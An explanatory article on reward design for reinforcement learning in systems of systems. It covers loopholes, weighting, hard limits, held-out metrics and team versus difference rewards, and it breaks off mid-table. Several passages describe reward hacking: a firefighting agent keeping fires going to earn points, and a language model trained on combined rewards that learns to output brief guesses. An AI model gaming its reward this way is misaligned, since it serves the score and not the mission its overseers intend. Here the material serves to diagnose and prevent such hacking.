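# Designing and checking reward functions for reinforcement learning in systems of systems

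## Background: systems of systems, learning from rewards, and loopholes

A system of systems is a set of independently run systems that together achieve something none of them can achieve alone. Power grids, emergency services and mixed fleets of aircraft are common examples. Engineers increasingly operate or coordinate such systems with reinforcement learning, in which software improves its behaviour by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives the learning software, or agent, a number after each action, and training strengthens behaviour that increases the total. Writing a good reward function is hard because it has to stand in for a purpose that people have rarely written down in full, and training favours behaviour that scores well whether or not it serves that purpose.

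### What counts as a system of systems

Maier (1998) proposed two criteria for a system of systems in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*. Operational independence means that each component can still do useful work for its own customers if the whole is taken apart. Managerial independence means that the components actually do run on their own, with separate owners who acquire them and keep operating them for their own purposes.

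Size, complexity and the distance between parts don't matter in Maier's definition. A missile is complicated, but its motor has no use apart from the missile, so Maier counts it as an ordinary system. An air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres is a system of systems if those parts can and do operate independently, even if they are all on one ship. The same network stops qualifying if a single owner removes the redundancy that lets the parts work alone.

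The definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (2019), an international standard, emphasizes the result of the systems' interaction, which is a capability that none of them has on its own. ISO/IEC/IEEE replaced that edition in 2026. The standard's term for each independent member is "constituent system".

*Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) gives an example of a system of systems. Several city councils in one metropolitan area each own drones and decide their missions. When a flood threatens, the available drones fly to the area as a flock, then split into smaller flocks to watch different parts of it. Any council can buy, upgrade or withdraw drones without asking the others, so whoever designs the flood mission knows only roughly which drones will be available.

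Maier sorted systems of systems into three types by who controls them. In 2008, the systems engineers Judith Dahmann and Kristen Baldwin added a fourth, the acknowledged type.

| Type | Who can give orders to whom | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes. The constituent systems could work alone but normally follow the centre's orders. | A hospital group whose head office can move patients and staff between hospitals |
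| Acknowledged | A designated manager has objectives and resources for the whole, but each owner keeps its own objectives and funding. Changes to a constituent system need its owner's agreement. | City emergency response with an appointed coordinator, where police, fire and ambulance services keep their own chiefs |
| Collaborative | Nobody can compel anybody. The main participants agree on common purposes and can refuse service to those who break the rules. | Separate railway companies that share timetables and tickets |
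| Virtual | Nobody gives orders, and there is no agreed purpose. | The World Wide Web |

*If you thought Systems Engineering was fun* (Kemp, 2022) describes how Britain's railways went from 150 separate companies in the 1840s to a collaborative system in the 1870s, with standard time, ticketing and revenue sharing. The companies collaborated because they found it paid better than competing. Kemp describes the acknowledged type of system of systems as one in which everyone works together "and Mary can decide when we disagree".

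Real systems do not always fit one type in the table. IEEE's *System Of Systems* lists emergency response as a typical application, but emergency response fits the acknowledged type only where a city has appointed a coordinator. A system's type can also change. The Internet began as a directed system under a US defence research agency and later became collaborative.

The type of system matters for rewards because it determines what a designer can require. Maier argues that the designer of a directed system can require a component to act against its own advantage, at least to some extent, but that this is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. For learning agents, this suggests that one designer may be able to write every agent's reward in a directed system, while each owner in a collaborative system will probably write its own. A designer who mistakes a collaborative system for a directed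 one will rely on cooperation that may not happen.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, software might learn to control a firefighting aircraft in a simulated wildfire. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the fire is, which way the wind blows and how much water is on board. An *action* is something the aircraft can do, such as refilling, flying to another sector or dropping its water. The *policy*, today usually a neural network, maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, a single number. An *episode* runs from a starting state until the fire is out or the simulator reaches its step limit. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

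*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the current state holds all the information from the past that affects what happens next.

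The agent's target is the *return*, the sum of rewards to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The choice of $\gamma$ can change what the agent learns to do. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 delayed by twenty steps has a present value of $10 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 1.2, so the aircraft does better to take a reward of 2 at once. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the delayed reward is worth about 8.2, and the aircraft does better to wait. Changing the length of the time step can also change the best policy, even if the reward function stays the same. If an engineer halves the simulator's time step and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.9, the same delay takes forty steps and the value of the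 delayed reward falls to about 0.15.

### Several learners at once

The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game. Each agent $i$ of the $N$ agents has its own action set $A_i$ and reward function $R_i$. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the *joint action*, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. The transition function is therefore $T(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, and agent $i$'s reward is $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N,s')$. In most versions the agents choose simultaneously, so none can see the others' current choices before acting.

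Each agent's learning changes the problem that the others face. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B's best policy is always to play paper. If A's policy then shifts, paper may become a bad choice, even though the rules of the game are the same. To B, the domain (everything the agents act in, from the dynamics to the simulator code) seems to have changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem.

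It also becomes hard to tell which agent's actions produced a reward. Suppose two agents gather resources on a grid and share a reward of +1 for each item either one collects. Agent A sees an item and mistakenly moves away from it just as agent B picks one up elsewhere. Both receive +1, and training may strengthen A's mistake. One well-known remedy is difference rewards, which subtract from the team's score what the team would have scored without the agent. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has ten possible actions, five agents have 100,000 joint actions and ten agents have ten billion.

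Researchers commonly judge a single agent's learning by its return. This doesn't work for a group, because one agent's reward can rise while another's falls, and every agent can do well by its own reward while the group does badly. Researchers therefore have to judge the outcome for the whole system, which requires a separate statement of the system's purpose.

### Objective, measure and reward

Objectives, metrics and rewards are different things, although people often use the words interchangeably. The *mission objective* is what the designers and owners want, whether or not any formula captures it. In the wildfire case, it might be to protect people, homes and forest. A *measure of effectiveness* is a number computed from outcomes, such as hectares burned by nightfall, that represents how well the objective was met. The *training reward* is the signal the agent learns from. Hectares burned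 may respond too slowly to any single action to guide learning, so a designer might instead give the agent one point for each load of water that lands on burning ground.

Something gets lost at each step. Hectares burned counts a village and a patch of scrub alike, and points for water drops count effort instead of results. Suppose training could produce any of three policies, with these invented but plausible figures for one episode without discounting:

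| Policy | Training reward (loads on burning ground) | Hectares burned |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the fire out quickly | 12 | 40 |
| Keeps the fire going and keeps dropping water on it | 60 | 300 |
| Wanders about and rarely drops water | 3 | 450 |

An effective learning algorithm will favour the policy that keeps the fire going. The payment per drop is a *loophole*: a feature of the reward or the domain that lets behaviour raise the training reward while serving the mission objective worse. *Reward hacking* is learned behaviour that uses a loophole. The loophole exists as soon as the designer writes the reward, even if no agent ever finds it. Nor does hacking require any intention to cheat, since training simply strengthens what pays. (There is a formal counterpart, hackability, which concerns whether two reward functions can rank the same policies in opposite orders.)

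The wandering policy also fails the mission, but it earns a low reward, which means the agent has failed to learn. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because more training or a better algorithm may fix the wandering policy but would probably make the fire-keeper more efficient at keeping fires going.

An agent can also earn a high reward in training and perform poorly later without having hacked the reward. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained coordinators to assign tactics to a simulated aerial firefighting fleet. A coordinator trained on the more forgiving of two scenarios beat both random tactics and a fixed heuristic in that scenario. In the more demanding scenario, with the same fleet and available tactics, it did no better than random. It had probably learned something that didn't carry over. The training scenarios are a more likely cause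 than the reward, because a coordinator trained on both scenarios, within the same training budget, matched each single-scenario coordinator in the scenario that coordinator was trained on. Before blaming the reward, a designer should check whether the agent ever trained under the conditions in which it failed.

Loopholes can also be in the domain. Suppose an agent loses a point for every hectare burned, but the simulator doesn't count ground burned beyond the edge of the map. The agent can then lose fewer points by letting the fire run off the map. The measure of effectiveness will look good too, because it uses the same faulty count, so a good score on it can't by itself show that a reward works as intended.

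### Why systems of systems make the problem harder

All of this can happen to a single agent with a single owner, but a system of systems has several owners, who may want different things. According to SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, each constituent system has its own local owner, users and development approach, and the collective objectives may differ from the local ones. The reward designer may have no single agreed objective to encode, and no authority to fix a flawed reward in somebody else's agent. Owners also change their systems on their own schedules, so a reward that was sound when the designer checked it can develop a loophole months later.

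Maier points out that the total cost of a system of systems may not fall on any single customer, which leaves no decision-maker for whom minimising it is important. Rewards can similarly omit harm to other owners. If one firefighting fleet earns points only for its own drops, it can raise its return by draining the nearest reservoir, which forces a second fleet to fly further for water. Unless someone has included the shared reservoir in a reward, no term in the first fleet's training reflects that harm.

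Some behaviour appears only when systems interact. SEBoK warns that the whole can behave unpredictably even when engineers understand each constituent system well. For example, Maier notes that the Internet's protocols are prone to collective breakdowns, that engineers had to choose parameters carefully to prevent network collapse, and that the design relies on its nodes to cooperate. With learning agents, interaction can also create loopholes that no agent could use alone. Suppose each aircraft earns a point for handing responsibility for a sector to another. Two aircraft can collect points by passing the same sector back and forth, but a lone aircraft cannot, so tests of each agent in isolation would never reveal the loophole.

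Reliance on simulators is another difficulty. According to SEBoK, end-to-end tests of a large system of systems are often impossible or far too expensive, which leaves data from live operations or estimates from models. Agents that need thousands of episodes of trial and error also have to get most of them in simulation. Every simplification in the simulator becomes part of the domain and so a possible loophole. For instance, Çetinkaya and colleagues assume perfect, real-time information, which no real fire crew has. Broader missions make this worse. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined possible uses in US military command and found that as applications broaden, simulation models grow and training becomes harder to define precisely. It recommended considering narrow AI on smaller problems before anything more ambitious.

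Most of this evidence is engineering experience with systems of systems in general. It doesn't measure how often learning agents hack rewards in them, so the conclusion that hacking is a bigger problem there is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Independence also helps, because when each constituent system can work without the others, owners can withdraw a misbehaving agent and fall back on something simpler. In air defence networks, the simplest fallback is a gunner with binoculars.

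### The order of work

Full training runs are expensive and failures in the field are more so, which is a reason to do the less expensive work first. The designer starts by stating the mission objective in measurable terms, then divides it into rewards for the constituent systems, allowing for owners who set their own agents' rewards. If learning is too slow, the designer adds intermediate rewards, taking care that they don't change the goal. The designer then does the checks that need no training: screening the domain for exploitable features, working through the written reward by hand, and testing candidate rewards in the simulator. After these checks, the designer makes pilot runs, which are small training runs meant to expose loopholes before the full run. The designer has to repair any problems found in the pilot runs before anyone decides whether to train at full scale or deploy. Every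 repair changes the reward or the domain, so the designer must then repeat the earlier checks.

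## Stating the mission objective in measurable terms

Designers must turn a mission statement such as "give the city early warning of floods" into quantities before they can use it to train or evaluate an agent. For the councils' flock of drones, the measure might be the number of minutes between the flood alarm and the first clear image of every inhabited district, at night, with six drones available. Raman and Murugesan (2022), in *Framework for Complex SoS Emergent Behavior Evolution Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish measures of effectiveness like this one from measures of performance, which describe attributes of a particular design, such as battery life. A flock with excellent batteries can still reach the last district an hour late, so it makes sense to settle the measures of effectiveness first.

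### Breaking the objective into a tree

Most objectives need several measures. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) applies a technique from requirements engineering, in which analysts split a broad goal into smaller ones until a sensor can measure each one. In its running example, a rover learning to park itself has a root goal that splits into four: park in an open spot, avoid collisions, finish quickly, and find a spot with enough space for handicapped parking. Avoiding collisions is a functional goal, meaning part of the task, while finishing quickly is non-functional because it concerns how the rover does the task.

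A designer can split a goal into subgoals with an AND refinement or an OR refinement. In an AND refinement, every subgoal contributes, and the parent's value is a weighted sum of the subgoals' values. In an OR refinement, one subgoal may be enough, and the designer chooses whether the parent takes the smallest or the largest of the subgoals' values. Each leaf of the goal tree has a utility function that turns a sensor reading into a number between 0 and 1. Each edge has a weight, 1 by default, which the designer can raise for an important goal or lower for an unreliable sensor.

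GO4RES then assembles the reward from the leaves upwards, dividing each weight in an AND refinement by the total for that split. By default the result is a cost, so lower is better, and a quantity that the designer wants to maximise enters as 1 minus its value. The rover's four main goals have weights of 1, 3, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 5.5:

$$C = \frac{1}{5.5}\cdot\frac{a+d}{2} + \frac{3}{5.5}\cdot\frac{m+b}{2} + \frac{1}{5.5}\,t + \frac{0.5}{5.5}\,v$$

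Here $a$ is the rover's angle to the parking lines, $d$ is its distance from the centre of the spot, $b$ is the pressure on its bumper, $t$ is the time taken and $v$ is the number of vehicles near the spot, all scaled from 0 to 1. The term $m = \min(0.3(1-l),\ 1-r)$ measures closeness to obstacles, where $l$ is the distance to the nearest object measured by a laser sensor (lidar) and $r$ is the distance measured by a forward-facing radar.

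The main benefit is that every term leads back to a goal that an owner can recognise and dispute. But the tree can mislead, so it helps to calculate the coefficients in the assembled formula. Collision avoidance has three times the weight of speed, but bumper pressure gets only half of that weight, so its coefficient is 3/11 against 2/11 for time. Saving the entire time allowance therefore makes up for two-thirds of the maximum bumper pressure. If a designer adds a third safety subgoal of equal weight, the bumper's coefficient falls to 2/11, the same as for time, so adding a safety measure reduces the penalty for collisions.

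The minimum in $m$ is a worse problem because, in a cost, it selects the sensor value that indicates less danger. Suppose the lidar detects a car almost touching the rover's side ($l = 0$) while the radar finds the way ahead nearly clear ($r = 0.9$). The lidar's value is 0.3 and the radar's is 0.1, so the cost uses 0.1. Chan and colleagues say the lidar's weight of 0.3 could reflect low trust in the lidar in fog, but a low weight shrinks the lidar's value and so makes the minimum more likely to select that value. Taking the maximum would fix both faults.

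Chan and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to choose the goals and weights. They demonstrate GO4RES by building the rover's formula and reconstructing a published formula that engineers used to evolve an antenna for a NASA mission. They don't test whether agents behave better as a result, so the main argument for GO4RES is that it makes a reward easier to read and revise.

### Earlier work on requirements and rankings

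Researchers were turning requirements into reward terms well before GO4RES. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, did so for a simulated factory in which up to eight agents carried items around a grid of 25 machines. Their full reward had these terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishing a processing task | +1.0 |
| Each time step | −0.1 |
| Using a machine | −0.2 |
| Trying to leave the permitted paths | −0.1 |
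| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Failing to freeze during an emergency signal | −1.0 |

Tasks and time were the primary terms, and the rest were secondary. The secondary terms reduced violations with both four and eight agents. They didn't slow the work with four agents, but with eight, the agents took longer to finish under all three learning algorithms the researchers tried.

Obeying the emergency signal conflicted with finishing quickly. Six agents that trained on the full reward from the start learned to obey the signal but failed to finish within the 50-step limit. When the researchers started with a simpler reward and added the remaining terms halfway through training, the agents obeyed the signal and finished in time. A complete and correct list of requirements can still be a poor reward to start training with, so it is worth writing the list separately from the reward.

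Ritz and colleagues suggest that a requirement the reward doesn't need may not belong in the specification. This seems doubtful for safety requirements. In their simulator, an agent that tried an illegal move simply stayed where it was, so it had nothing to gain by trying. In a real factory, an illegal move might have worse consequences, and the owners would still want to count the violations.

Unlike the factory, which had one set of goals, a system of systems has goals at two levels. Raman and Murugesan (2022) used a matrix that "relates and ranks" the constituent systems' measures against those of the whole. They applied it to a simulated power grid of microgrids, which are small local networks with their own generators and customers. An agent in a microgrid chose a number between 0 and 1, and the matrix determined the desired range for that number. In one scenario, the agent received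 a reward of 200 or more for a value between 0.1 and 0.4 and a penalty of 100 for a value below 0.1.

When the grid's behaviour changed, the desired range changed too. Agents adapted if the new range overlapped the old one or differed moderately from it, but they couldn't adapt to drastic changes in a reasonable number of episodes. Another weakness is that the reward depends on the agent's action and not on what happens to the grid. The ranking influences training only through the choice of range, so if that range stops producing good outcomes, the agent will still receive the full reward.

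### Every weight is an exchange rate

In the factory, one violation of the emergency signal costs as much as ten steps of delay, whether or not a factory manager would accept that trade. Any weighted sum sets prices like this. Suppose the councils score their drones by

$$J = -T - 20L$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes until the drones have photographed every district and $L$ is the number of drones lost. A cautious plan takes 50 minutes and loses no drones, so it scores −50. A fast plan takes 25 minutes and loses one, so it scores −45 and wins. If the weight on a lost drone rises from 20 to 30, the fast plan scores −55 and the cautious plan wins. With weights $w_T$ and $w_L$, one drone is worth $w_L/w_T$ minutes.

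Owners can't easily say whether 20 is the right weight, but they can say whether they would sacrifice a drone to get the pictures 20 minutes sooner. They may well disagree, since the council that loses the drone may not be the one that gets the warning. Scaling also changes how much a minute counts relative to a drone. If a designer divides $T$ by the longest time allowed and later extends that limit from 60 minutes to 120, each minute counts for half as much, even though the weights stay the same.

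It helps to compare the chosen rate with how much relaxing the requirement would actually save. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for heating and cooling in simulated buildings, where the official score gave comfort a weight of 0.6 and energy cost and carbon 0.2 each. With a planner that predicts the effects of each action, giving up one unit of comfort saved only about 0.15 units of weighted energy cost and carbon, a figure called the shadow price of the requirement. Since the score deducted 0.6 for the same unit of comfort, keeping the buildings comfortable was clearly worthwhile.

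However, the shadow price varied between buildings. The penalty weight that worked best on the training buildings slightly outperformed a strict comfort limit there, but it scored 3.9% worse than the limit on 48 new buildings. Tuned weights will probably have the same problem in a system of systems whose members join and leave.

### Priority orders and hard limits

Owners who don't want to trade one measure against another can use a priority order, also called a lexicographic order. They compare plans on the most important measure and use the next one only to break a tie. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes the principle that no improvement on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) applies such an order to planning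 routes for several agents.

When objectives are strictly ranked, a lower-ranked objective matters only if plans tie on those above it, and exact ties are rare. If warning time ranks first, a plan that takes 24.9 minutes and loses three drones beats one that takes 25 minutes and loses none. Rounding times to the nearest five minutes would make these plans tie, so drone losses would decide between them, but the designer would then have to justify the five-minute interval.

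The other option is a hard limit, such as "lose at most one drone, and within that limit minimise the time". Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should start from limits whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A weight sets a trade-off but does not specify what level the system will reach, so finding a suitable weight takes trial and error. In one of their examples, getting a neural network down to the required size took seven full training runs. They also point out that someone can quietly relax a requirement by lowering its weight and call it tuning, whereas a change to a stated limit is visible.

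In some problems, no penalty weight gives the same solution as the original limit. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to a limit on $\sin x$. If the limit is 0.5, the minimum is at $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is at $x = 0$, which satisfies the limit but raises $\cos x$ to 1. At $c = 1$ the two points tie, so no value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$.

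A plan that satisfies a limit in training may break it in new conditions, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Sometimes no available action satisfies the limit, so the designer needs a fallback rule. A limit can also be stricter than the requirement justifies. When Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of comfort in the score to well below its shadow price, a penalty outperformed the strict limit by up to 28%.

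Chen and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. Policies with a fixed penalty for discomfort never learned to keep the buildings comfortable, even though the penalty's weight was large enough in theory. A penalty that grew for as long as comfort fell short worked much better. For most missions, a sensible starting point is to set limits on the few things the owners refuse to trade off and use weights for the rest.

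### When the combination is the flaw

Adding sensible measures together can itself create a loophole. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short response. After training on correctness alone, one model, Qwen3-4B, solved 63% of the test problems in at least one of four attempts. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it solved 22%, and its responses had shrunk to bare guesses.

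Li and colleagues' mathematical model shows how training can favour guessing over careful work when brevity is easier to earn than correctness, even if both rewards measure the right things. Suppose guessing is always brief and is correct 10% of the time, while careful work is brief 10% of the time and correct 91% of the time. With one point for each, guessing earns 1.10 points on average and careful work 1.01, so training favours guessing. If correctness matters nine times as much as brevity (weights of 0.9 and 0.1), guessing is worth 0.19 and careful work 0.83. Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking and define it as a property of the combined reward, not of any single component.

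Giving brevity a smaller weight works in this calculation but was unreliable in training. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, Qwen3-4B still solved only 21% of the problems. The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and rescales the differences between their rewards. When every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and rescaling restores length's full influence however small its weight. Designers should therefore check how their algorithm rescales rewards before relying on the weights they chose.

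Li and colleagues had more success with a gate, which gives credit for the secondary measure only when the primary one succeeds:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $R_P$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_A$ is 1 for a short answer and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. After training with this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of the problems, with responses 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The equivalent for the flood drones would be to reward a drone for saving battery only once it has photographed its district. Otherwise, it could earn the reward by staying on the ground.

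These experiments used single language models. The gate also requires one measure to have clear priority, and the owners of a system of systems may not agree on which. But the failure can occur wherever an easy reward is used alongside a hard one, so it will probably occur in systems of systems too.

### Choosing a held-out metric

The combined reward can keep rising while the mission suffers, so it can't reveal this kind of flaw. The designer needs a held-out metric, a measure of the mission objective that is used only to judge the result and never in training. For a firefighting fleet, it might be the area burned. For simulated cyber defence, it might be a score computed from the true state of the network. It is best to choose the metric before training begins, because promising early results could bias the choice.

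*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a rising training score alongside falling independently assessed performance as the typical warning sign of an exploit. Some exploits don't produce this pattern, because they are present from the start or leave real performance unchanged. The paper therefore recommends reporting both numbers separately rather than the gap between them, which can mislead because it depends on the units of the training score.

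A held-out metric should share as little as possible with the training reward. In its safety experiments, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a large model as a judge for evaluation but deliberately kept it out of the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training score with the unanimous verdicts of three stronger models. Both scores used the same list of criteria, so the comparison could expose a weak grader but not a bad criterion. A held-out metric can also share the simulator's faults, as the count of hectares burned did when the fire ran off the map. Having rescue staff review a sample of the flood drones' images would be slower than automatic scoring but more independent.

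The designer should write down the metric's formula, the test scenarios and the passing score, and get the owners to agree to them. Even if the designer keeps the metric out of the reward code, trying twenty rewards and keeping the one with the best held-out score still optimises that metric. It is safer to reserve some scenarios that nobody looks at until the final decision.

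## Dividing the objective among the constituent systems

Once the owners have agreed on a measure for the whole mission, the designer must choose the reward each agent will learn from. A *team reward* gives every agent the system-level measure. A *local reward* is based on an agent's own results, such as the districts one drone has photographed. A *difference reward* equals the amount by which an agent's presence raises the system-level measure.

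A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Two drones each choose between site A, worth 10 to the team, and site B, worth 6. A site counts only once even if both drones visit it, so the best plan is for one drone to visit each site, for a total of 16.

| Where the drones go | Team value, and team reward for each drone | Local reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 | 10 each | 0 each |
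| One at A, one at B | 16 | 10 at A, 6 at B | 10 at A, 6 at B |
| Both at B | 6 | 6 each | 0 each |

Here the local reward gives each drone the full value of its site. A drone therefore receives more at A wherever the other goes, so both learn to choose A and the team gets 10 instead of 16. Under the difference reward, each drone receives 0 when both are at A, because the team would still get 10 without it. Either drone can gain 6 by moving to B, and once they are at different sites, neither gains by moving again. Under the team reward, the drones also do better by separating, since the reward rises from 10 to 16.

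Dividing a site's value among its visitors fixes the local reward only for some site values. It works here because two drones at A would get 5 each, and one of them could get 6 by moving to B. If B were worth only 4, both drones would stay at A and the team would get 10 instead of 14. The difference reward would still give a drone 4 for moving to B.

### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, defined two properties that help to explain these results. A reward is *factored* if it rises whenever a change in the agent's own action raises the system-level measure, and falls whenever such a change lowers it. Let $z$ stand for the actions of all the agents, $G(z)$ for the system-level measure and $g_i(z)$ for agent $i$'s reward. For any $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s action, a factored reward satisfies

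$$\operatorname{sgn}[g_i(z') - g_i(z)] = \operatorname{sgn}[G(z') - G(z)]$$

where sgn is the sign of a number: positive, negative or zero. The team reward is factored automatically, because it equals $G$. The local reward in the example isn't. When one of two drones at A moves to B, its own reward falls from 10 to 6 while the team's value rises from 10 to 16.

*Learnability* measures how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own actions compared with the actions of others. In simplified notation, it is the ratio

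$$\Lambda_i(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert g_i(z_{-i}, z'_i) - g_i(z)\rvert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert g_i(z'_{-i}, z_i) - g_i(z)\rvert}$$

where $z_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $z_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and the averages run over alternative actions $z'$. The numerator is the signal that the agent is trying to detect and the denominator is the noise from everyone else. The local reward in the example has infinite learnability, because the other drone's choice never affects it.

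A reward generally can't be both perfectly learnable and perfectly aligned with the team's objective. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the agent's own action, so it always ranks A and B in the same order. But B is the better choice for the team when the other drone is at A, and A is better when the other drone is at B, so any reward that ignores the other drone must be wrong in one of these cases. Wolpert and Tumer give a simpler example, in which one agent chooses a number $x$, another chooses $y$, and $G = xy$. Raising $x$ increases $G$ if $y$ is positive and decreases it if $y$ is negative, so no reward based on $x$ alone can always agree with $G$.

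The conflict between factoredness and learnability disappears when an agent's best action never depends on what the others do. If each drone had its own city to photograph and the team's score were the sum of their scores, a local reward would be both factored and perfectly learnable. Checking for this first can save designers from building a more complicated reward than they need.

### Why the difference reward is factored

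The difference reward for agent $i$ is

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where $G(z_{-i})$ is the value of the system-level measure without agent $i$. This second term depends on what the other agents do but not on agent $i$'s action. If only agent $i$ changes its action, the term stays the same and

$$D_i(z') - D_i(z) = G(z') - G(z).$$

The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the system-level measure. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. They also proved that a reward is factored whenever it is an increasing function of $G$, even if the function varies with the other agents' actions. A designer can choose any reward from this family, and one reason to choose the difference reward is that subtracting $G(z_{-i})$ usually removes a lot of noise.

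A factored reward guarantees only that when one agent changes its action and the others don't, its reward moves in the same direction as $G$. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a test problem in which a site counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it together. If a site needs two rovers and both are elsewhere, a rover that goes there alone adds nothing to $G$. Its difference reward is therefore 0, which gives it no incentive to go, and neither does the team reward. Simultaneous changes can also cause problems. In the drone example, two drones at A may both move to B and leave the team with 6. Random exploration will usually separate them eventually, but the reward doesn't determine which drone should move.

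### Why the team reward becomes too noisy

The team reward works about as well as the difference reward with two drones, but much worse with 100. Suppose the 100 drones work in 50 pairs, and each pair has its own sites A and B with the same values as before. Early in training, every drone chooses at random. A drone's pair then earns 13 on average if the drone chooses A (either 10 or 16) and 11 if it chooses B (either 16 or 6), so A is better by 2 points on average.

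The team's total, however, varies between attempts with a standard deviation of about 30, and the other 49 pairs cause nearly all of that variation. A drone learning from the team reward would need to try each site about 1,800 times to estimate the 2-point advantage with a standard error of 1. Under the difference reward, 34 tries of each site are enough, because the other 49 pairs contribute equally to $G(z)$ and $G(z_{-i})$ and cancel out. If there were only one pair, a drone learning from the team reward would also need 34 tries of each site.

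Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the same growth in noise for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in whatever direction seems to raise the reward. With a team reward, the variance of agent $i$'s estimated direction is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g^{\,i}) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

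where $N$ is the number of agents. In a simple game in which agents shared limited resources, the measured variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

An older experiment shows the effect on learning time. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each chose one night a week to visit a bar. A night was worth most to the group when six agents came. When all seven nights counted, agents with the team reward took 6,500 weeks to reach the best outcome, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. When only one night counted, agents with the team reward took 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long. A local reward that divided each night's value among the agents present did very badly, and the results got worse as the agents learned. When only one night counted, this reward gave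 every agent a reason to choose that night, and the crowding reduced the total value.

Large teams can sometimes learn from a team reward if they can repeat the same problem. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, runs eight independent teams on each problem. It gives every member of team $g$ the same score,

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where $R_g$ is the team's reward, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation for the eight teams, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Behaviour common to good and bad teams cancels out, and training reinforces whatever separates them. This corrects for some problems being harder than others, but it doesn't remove the noise from teammates. In the 100-drone example, nearly all the noise would remain. Comparing whole teams is probably most useful when every member runs the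 same policy, so that training can pool the experience of all of them.

### Team, local and mixed rewards in packet routing

Agents may perform better with an imperfect reward that they can learn from than with a correct one that they can't. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) compares several rewards on three simulated computer networks. The agents were routers that decided how to split traffic among the available paths. The goal was to minimise the fraction of capacity in use on the busiest link.

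The team reward was 1 minus the utilisation of the busiest link in the network. One local reward depended only on the links attached to the router, while a broader one depended on every link over which the router could send traffic. Mixed rewards added a local reward to the team reward. Fading rewards did the same but gradually reduced the weight of the local reward during training. Each entry below gives the percentage of ten runs that converged, followed by the average utilisation of the busiest link (lower is better).

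| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 30%, 0.77 | 30%, 0.73 | 10%, 0.80 |
| Local, attached links | 50%, 0.80 | 40%, 0.73 | 30%, 0.75 |
| Local, reachable links | 50%, 0.74 | 50%, 0.62 | 20%, 0.70 |
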